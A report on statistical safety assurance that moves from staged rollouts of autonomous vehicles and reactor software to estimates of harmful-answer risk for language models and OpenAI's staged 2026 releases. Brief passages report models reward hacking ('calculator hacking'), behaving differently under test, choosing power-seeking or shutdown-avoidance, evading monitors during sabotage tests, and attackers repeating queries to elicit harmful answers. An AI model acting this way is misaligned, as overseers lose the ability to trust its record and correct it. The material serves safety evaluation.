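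At the end of the pilot, the fleet has completed 120 vehicle-months of operation and has a horizon of 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to reach that horizon. With ten more arriving every month, the fleet covers about 5h + 5h² vehicle-months in the next h months, so it reaches 600 in less than 11 months. In calendar time, the horizon shrinks slightly further in the first weeks of production, to a minimum of about 10 months, and then grows again as the larger fleet adds to the record.

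If 10 months is too short a margin, the manufacturer can start more slowly. With three vehicles a month for the first year of production and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. The horizon is shortest around month 30, half a year before production speeds up, because it already extends into the period of faster growth. The slower start leaves the manufacturer with 84 fewer vehicles at the end of the first year.

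Production ends after 16 years and each vehicle retires at the age of 25, so the fleet accumulates more than half a million vehicle-months over its lifetime. Once the fleet has completed a sixth of that without a mishap, the horizon covers all its remaining operation. It reaches this point about 13 years after the pilot begins, with almost 30 years of operation still to come. From then on, the assessor can guarantee a 95% probability that no vehicle of this type will ever have a mishap due to its design. That claim has the same form as aviation's whole-life requirement.

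Whole-life assurance is possible here because a system with no dangerous fault stays safe however long it operates. The assessor could guarantee a 92% probability of a mishap-free life before any vehicle operated. Thirteen years of operation without a mishap raise this to 95%, so most of the assurance comes from the prior confidence. A critic who accepts only 50% prior confidence would get a far weaker guarantee from the same record.

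### A 10% limit at every stage

Keeping the risk of each stage below 10% doesn't keep the risk of the whole programme below 10%. Suppose an assessor is 50% sure that a car has no dangerous fault, and a car with such a fault would average one accident per million kilometres. The car has driven 100,000 kilometres without an accident. The regulator knows the 50% figure but not the accident rate, and approves an extension if it can show with CBI that there is at least a 90% chance of no accident. Each extension can then add up to 46% to the total distance driven so far.

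| Extension | Total distance by the end | Risk of an accident in this extension | Risk of an accident in any extension so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 146,000 km | 2% | 2% |
| 4th | 460,000 km | 6% | 14% |
| 7th | 1.4 million km | 10% | 35% |
| 9th | 3.1 million km | 7% | 45% |
| 11th | 6.6 million km | 1% | 47% |

Each extension meets the limit, but the programme as a whole has a 47% chance of an accident. An accident happens only if the car is faulty, and a faulty car is almost certain to have one within 6.6 million kilometres.

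As with the growing test fleet, only the prior confidence limits the total risk. If P is the prior probability that the pfd is zero, the risk of ever having a mishap is at most 1 − P. A regulator who wants to limit this risk to 10% over the whole programme must therefore ask for 90% prior confidence, or for evidence about how bad a faulty car could be.

Expanding the fleet in stages reduces the number of accidents, provided the regulator stops the programme at the first one. If the developer had begun with 1,000 of these faulty cars, each driving 10,000 kilometres a month, about ten accidents would have happened in the first month. In the staged programme, the first accident happens while few cars are on the road.

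The limit of 1 − P applies only if the good case is a pfd of exactly zero. For a car on public roads, the assessor may have 80% confidence in a bound of 10^(−8) accidents per kilometre, as in the example of the growing test fleet. The guarantee before operation starts then declines with the planned distance D:

0.8 × e^(−D/100,000,000).

| Planned distance | 80% confidence that the pfd is zero | 80% confidence that it is at most 10^(−8) per km |
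|---|---|---|
| 1 million km | 80% | 79% |
| 10 million km | 80% | 72% |
| 100 million km | 80% | 29% |
| 1 billion km | 80% | 0.004% |

For a test fleet, the two columns hardly differ. Over 100 million kilometres, a car whose accident rate is exactly at the bound has only a 37% chance of avoiding an accident, so even complete certainty about the bound would not support a claim of no accidents. To keep that chance at 90%, the assessor needs a bound ten times lower for every tenfold increase in the planned distance. For 10 billion kilometres, the bound would have to be about 10^(−11) per kilometre, a thousand times below the human benchmark. Confidence in such a bound is harder to justify than confidence that the cars meet the original requirement for mass use, so for these cars the series of claims does not lead to certification.

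### Between the first accident and reliable statistics

Even an acceptably safe car will eventually have an accident. A car that exactly meets a target of 10^(−8) fatal accidents per kilometre has a 10% chance of a fatal accident in its first 10 million kilometres.

The earlier the first accident happens, the more alarming it is. A car that meets the safety target has only a 0.1% chance of a fatal accident in its first 100,000 kilometres, so Bishop and colleagues find it reasonable for an accident that early to destroy all confidence. An accident at 10 million kilometres is more ambiguous evidence.

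Suppose an assessor gives an 80% probability that a car is at the target and 20% that it is ten times worse. Ten million kilometres without an accident raise the 80% to 91%. A fatal accident at that point lowers it to 50%, since the worse car would be ten times as likely to have one. With no further accidents, the assessor returns to 80% after a total of about 26 million kilometres and reaches 95% after 43 million. This prior is far too simple for a real decision, but the example shows that confidence can recover after a fatal accident.

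After enough fatal accidents, estimating their rate no longer requires a prior. But if the cars were at the target rate, a fleet driving at Waymo's mid-2026 pace would take about 30 years to have the roughly 96 fatal accidents needed to estimate it to within 20%.

Telling an acceptable car from one ten times worse takes much less driving. Over 100 million kilometres, which the same fleet would cover in about four months, the acceptable car averages one fatal accident and the worse car ten. A regulator who rejected any car with more than four fatal accidents would wrongly reject the acceptable car 0.4% of the time and wrongly accept the worse one 3% of the time. The regulator would still have to decide what to do after each of the first few accidents. Bishop and colleagues describe their 2022 method as inadequate for this stage, which they list among the most urgent subjects for further work.

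### Testing again after a failure

In the simplest version of CBI, one mishap permanently reduces the guarantee to zero. A fault-free system can't have a mishap, so a mishap proves the system has a fault. The assessor has said nothing about how often a faulty system fails, so the worst case is one that fails on almost every demand.

Safety engineers faced the same problem with a reactor protection system that had to complete about 4,600 test demands without a failure. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) asked how long the next test should be if the system failed and its developers repaired the fault. One proposal was to start the same test again and ignore everything before the repair. This rule is less strict than it looks, because it ignores the failure as well as the earlier successes. With unlimited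 attempts, any system that can pass the test will eventually do so by luck, even if nobody repairs anything.

Littlewood and Wright instead keep the whole record, including the failure. The second test can then be longer or shorter than the first, depending on when the failure occurred, if the goal is a bound on the pfd.

For a period claim, the second test is always longer. After f failures in n demands, the uniform prior gives a probability of no failure in the next T demands of approximately

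[n/(n + T)]^(f + 1).

Showing a 99% probability that a system will handle its next 46 demands without failure takes 4,602 test demands if it never fails and 9,229 if it fails once. Even if the failure comes on the last demand of the first test, the system must handle another 4,627 without failing. The calculation assumes that the repair left the probability of failure on demand (pfd) unchanged. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a more cautious assessor would allow for a repair that introduces a new and worse fault.

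### The conservative calculation with failures

Salako and Muhammad extended CBI to records that include failures. The assessor divides the possible values of the pfd into ranges and states a prior probability p for each. After f failures and s successes, the guaranteed probability C of T further successes is the smallest possible value of

Σ p x^f (1 − x)^(s+T) / Σ p x^f (1 − x)^s,

where the sums run over the ranges and x is a pfd chosen from each range. As in the case without failures, the worst distribution puts all the belief in a range on a single value.

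Their theorem identifies those values by means of two turning points, both of which satisfy

(1 − y)^T × [f − (f + s + T)y] / [f − (f + s)y] = C.

The upper turning point lies above the observed failure frequency, f/(f + s). A system at this point could plausibly have produced the record and is likely to fail again, so it is the most damaging possibility. The assessor places belief in the range that contains this point exactly on it, and moves belief in the ranges on either side to the end nearest to it. The lower turning point lies below f/(f + s + T), where systems are so reliable that they would hardly ever have produced the observed failures. Below the lower turning point, the assessor moves belief towards zero, which makes the record even less likely under those beliefs and reduces their weight. For the range that contains the lower turning point, the assessor has to try both ends.

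Salako and Muhammad apply this to the cautious assessor described earlier, who takes only the probabilities of three ranges from the uniform prior. The first range ends at a pfd of one in a million, and the second ends at either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. These are the total numbers of demands needed for a 99% probability of handling the next 46:

| Failures so far | Uniform prior | CBI, second range up to 1 in 10,000 | CBI, second range up to 1 in 100,000 |
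|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 40,440 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 (published figure) | 62,567 |

The published figure of 52,320 demands appears to be too low. It matches the result of placing the belief for the second range at the lower end of that range, but placing it at the upper end is worse. With the belief at the upper end, 52,320 demands guarantee only about 98.9%, and reaching the required 99% takes about 61,100. With the corrected figure, one failure adds about 14,000 demands to the cautious assessor's test, compared with about 4,600 under the uniform prior.

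### When no further testing can suffice

After a failure, some assessors can never recover the confidence they need. The worst distribution places belief in the lowest range at a pfd of exactly zero, and the failure has ruled that value out. The best remaining belief is in the second range, and the worst pfd in that range is its upper end, y₂. However many successes follow, the guarantee can't rise above

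(1 − y₂)^T.

If the second range ends at a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000, the guarantee for the next 46 demands cannot exceed 95.5%. A 99% guarantee is possible only if the range ends below about 1 in 4,600. With only two ranges, the second ends at a pfd of 1 and the guarantee stays at zero. Salako and Muhammad do not accept that this must be too pessimistic, because the assessor has given no evidence against the worst case.

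A strong belief that the system is fault-free doesn't help after a failure, because the failure eliminates that belief along with the belief in the lowest range of failure probabilities. In one example, the assessor is 90% sure that the software is fault-free and wants it to handle another 10,000 demands without failing. After a failure, the guaranteed probability of this can recover to at most 90.5% if the next two ranges end at 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000, and to at most 0.0045% if they end at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. An assessor who wants to continue after a failure must therefore have evidence beforehand about how often a faulty system would fail.

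The same method shows how an accident would affect the test fleet example. Suppose the decision maker is 80% sure that the car's accident rate is between 10^(−9) and 10^(−8) per kilometre, and knows nothing about the other 20%. Without an accident, about 350,000 kilometres of driving would justify a 90% guarantee for the next million. With one accident, the same guarantee would require about 19 million kilometres. Nine test cars would need more than 17 years to drive that far, so for a small test fleet, one accident is hardly different from a total loss of confidence.

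Surprisingly, recovery is harder if the belief allows for safer cars. If the range of accident rates starts at 10^(−10) instead of 10^(−9), the distance needed to recover rises from 19 million to about 33 million kilometres. A car with such a low rate is less likely to have caused the accident, so the accident is stronger evidence against that rate.

For less critical systems, Salako and Muhammad also outline a claim that allows a stated number of future failures instead of none. Such a claim could suit a fleet so large that a period without accidents is no longer realistic. The assessor would still have to justify a prior probability for each range.

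### Counting accidents when developers repair faults

Repairs make it possible to limit the total number of accidents even as a fleet grows. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, assumes that a program has N dangerous faults and that developers remove a fault with probability p_fix each time it causes a failure. Each fault then causes 1/p_fix failures on average before it disappears. If a failure leads to an accident with probability p_acc, the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is at most

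N × p_acc / p_fix.

This bound doesn't depend on the size of the fleet or on how often the software fails, as long as the whole fleet stops operating during each repair. In Bishop's hypothetical aviation example, the software has one dangerous fault, p_fix is 10%, and backup systems and pilots prevent an accident in 999 of every 1,000 failures. The expected number of failures is then at most 10, and the expected number of accidents is at most 0.01. If manufacturers deliver ten aircraft a month and the fleet keeps flying during a three-month repair, the bounds rise to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents.

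Averaged over five years of deliveries, the accident rate in the second case is at most 1.3 × 10^(−9) per hour, close to aviation's requirement of 10^(−9). Without repairs it could be 10^(−7). Even with repairs, the rate could be that high until the fault is removed, so the first passengers might face 100 times the permitted risk. Bishop notes that regulators don't currently accept such an argument, and suggests using it to support a claim that the software has no dangerous faults. If that claim were wrong, there would still be about a 98% chance that the fault never caused an accident.

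The bound is less reassuring for a driving system trained by machine learning. With 1,000 dangerous faults, a 1% chance that a failure causes an accident, and repairs that succeed half the time, the bound is 20 accidents. If retraining removes one fault but creates another, neither the number of faults nor the number of accidents has a fixed limit.

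## From a small trial to mass use of a language model

A developer can move a language model from a small trial to general use within days, whereas a carmaker has to build every car it adds to a fleet. The natural unit of exposure is a request, in which a user asks for something and the model answers. The mishap considered here is a harmful answer, such as working instructions for making a poison gas.

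Suppose a developer tests a new model on 10,000 requests representative of later use, checks every answer, and finds none harmful. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the model would give about 300,000 harmful answers in a billion requests. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial can't show this. A model that gives one harmful answer per million requests would have a 99% chance of passing the same trial, and would then give about 1,000 harmful answers in a billion requests.

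The trial supports a claim about only a short period of operation. With 80% prior confidence that the model never gives a harmful answer, CBI guarantees a probability of almost 90% that the next 30,000 answers will be harmless. A service that handles a billion requests a day gives 30,000 answers in less than three seconds.

### Forecasting the riskiest requests

An ordinary test records only whether each answer was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. The researchers call the chance that a query produces the behaviour being studied its *elicitation probability*, which here is 0.001.

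Their method uses the riskiest queries in a small evaluation to forecast the riskiest query in a much larger deployment:

1. Draw a sample of queries like those expected in deployment, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the fraction S of evaluation queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
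4. The riskiest of n deployment queries should lie near the top 1/n of all queries. Setting S to 1/n gives its score, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. (The published formula has the wrong sign before b.)
5. Convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. The largest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability moves towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

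Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the riskiest query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁴), and the threshold for the riskiest 1% is 1 in a million (10⁶). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, between the riskiest 1 in 100 queries and the riskiest 1 in 1,000. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by a third with each further tenfold step.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
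|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 15 |
| 1 billion | about 45% |

If the model answered each of the 1,000 evaluation queries once, the chance of seeing a harmful answer would be about 1 in 6,000. The fitted line implies that this chance rises to roughly 10% over 100,000 queries.

That second figure is what Jones and colleagues call the *aggregate risk*, the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once:

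1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

One minus the aggregate risk is the probability of no mishap in n requests, which is the quantity in a period claim. Unlike the CBI guarantee, the forecast is a single best estimate with no margin for error. The forecasting paper leaves uncertainty estimates to later work.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To study misuse, Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them on requests about ten chemical and nine biological dangers. A version of Claude without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 queries for each danger. To save computing time, most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword instead of sampling many complete answers. The evaluations used 100 to 1,000 queries. The simulated deployments used 10,000 to 90,000, or up to 500,000 for aggregate risk.

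The table converts the average logarithmic errors into factors. The simpler method fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of fitting a line to the ten riskiest.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, ten riskiest queries | Typical error, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 times | 235 times |
| Fraction of queries above a risk threshold | 6 times | 4,500 times |
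| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 19 times | 330 times |

Forecasts were more accurate with larger evaluations. Those from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Errors still matter for a release decision, because with a 19-fold error in either direction, a forecast aggregate risk of 1% could mean a true risk of 0.05% or 19%. The method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

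A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. They predicted 75% of the cases in which the riskiest query's elicitation probability exceeded 50% in deployment but not in the evaluation. But with 100 to 500 answers per query, this method can hardly measure elicitation probabilities far below 1 in 500, which would still produce harmful answers in a service with billions of requests.

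They also forecast whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, using 100,000 sets of standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal curve. The questions were multiple-choice, and the model might act differently in a real task.

The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at such scales, but checking this would require billions of test queries.

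### Follow-up work in 2026

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the forecast normally tends to overestimate the risk, but can underestimate it when deployment contains a rare group of high-failure requests that the evaluation lacks. For example, suppose one query in 5,000 uses an obscure language in which the model gives harmful answers half the time. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none of these, in which case its ten riskiest queries would not reveal the problem. A deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about 20 and produce about ten harmful answers.

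One proposed remedy is to train models so that their failures are easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes randomly dividing training tasks into a small set and a large set, then fine-tuning the model so that a forecast from the small set matches the worst case in the large set. This would better inform the decision to release a model, but would not necessarily make its failures rarer.

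Other researchers have worked on measuring the probabilities themselves. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives a method for estimating the probability of individual rare events, and these estimates could be used in the 2025 forecasts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that forecasts made from 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests were reliable for the remaining 70%. This is a mild test, because the second part is only 2.3 times as large as the first and all the requests are paraphrases of just 309.

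OpenAI has instead tried to forecast rates of misbehaviour from real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had the new model write another. An automated grader checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with those observed after release. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates.

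The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of cheating on the measure used in training. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the observed rate was 35.2. Over a billion answers, that would mean 352,000 cases instead of 17,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, particularly in the tools available to the model, and think engineers can reduce them.

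Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were more accurate where rates changed substantially. The study also set a detection threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour. A kind of misbehaviour just below that threshold could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion answers.

### Where the comparison with driving fails

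Unlike a car in traffic, a language model has some users who try to make it fail, testing thousands of wordings to get a harmful answer. If one request in 100,000 comes from a skilled attacker, a representative trial of 10,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing no such requests. A billion requests would contain about 10,000 of them.

Attackers can also repeat a promising request. If a query has a 1% chance of eliciting a harmful answer, sending it 300 times gives a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer. An attacker who succeeds can publish the wording for others to copy, which makes more failures likely. Jones and colleagues consider only attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers, and assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

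Even without attackers, requests are not a fixed random sample, because people find new uses for a more capable model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. Some models also recognise tests and behave differently in them. Testing with real conversations reduces this problem because they resemble ordinary use.

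A request is also a poor unit for measuring the use of a model that works alone for hours and takes many actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of such a model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. The small trial was useful because it exposed failures, which is a different benefit from providing a failure-free record to support a longer period of operation.

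The prior belief in CBI is also harder to justify. Jones and colleagues found small but non-zero elicitation probabilities for many queries that a model nearly always refuses. An assessor can therefore hardly claim that the model's failure probability is zero, only that it is very small. Attackers also look for the requests where that probability is largest.

The severity of a mishap can also make a period claim necessary for mass use. Mass use of cars requires a rate claim, but if a single answer from a language model could help someone cause a catastrophe, even one such answer in a billion may be too many. The developer then needs to claim, as in civil aviation, that no mishap will occur during the whole deployment. For a 90% chance of no mishap in a billion requests, the rate must be about 1 in 10 billion, and demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would take almost 30 billion test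 requests without a mishap.

### OpenAI's limited releases in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model.

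In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company states that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Neither that document nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch, gives a numerical probability of avoiding severe harm for a stated period or number of requests. The figures they do give describe test results:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to obtain forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
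- In tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none.
- In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results support the claim that Astra is safer than its predecessor, but they can't replace a period claim. If the outcomes were independent, an attacker who made ten requests like those in the refusal test would have a 59% chance of Astra failing to refuse at least one. OpenAI relies on further layers of protection to stop such attacks, and the refusal rate doesn't show how often all the layers fail together. The result of zero is also limited, because even 100 tests without a failure would leave a 95% upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. The halved number of flags doesn't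 give an absolute rate of harm either.

OpenAI also reports that Astra can sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers instruct it to carry out sabotage, so a clean operating record could omit failures that the monitors missed.

Later that month, OpenAI proposed that developers should document the safety of their most advanced training runs before continuing them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team would write a dissenting report with an independent assessment of the risk, and each senior reviewer could veto the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only training by reinforcement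 learning (rewarding a model for good results), not internal or external deployment.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before outside release. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra under this approach. The stages resemble those of a growing test fleet, but the method of approval differs. Reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient, while CBI calculates how much operation the evidence from the previous stage supports.

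A developer could make such a calculation for a closed trial. Suppose 1,000 vetted testers each send 100 requests a day, or three million a month. With 80% prior confidence that severely harmful answers are rarer than one in a billion, a million requests without such an answer would support a probability of almost 90% that the next month passes without one. This assumes that the testers keep using the model in the same way. If the developer then opened the model to the public, the trial record would be much weaker evidence, because vetted testers may send few of the requests that an attacker would.
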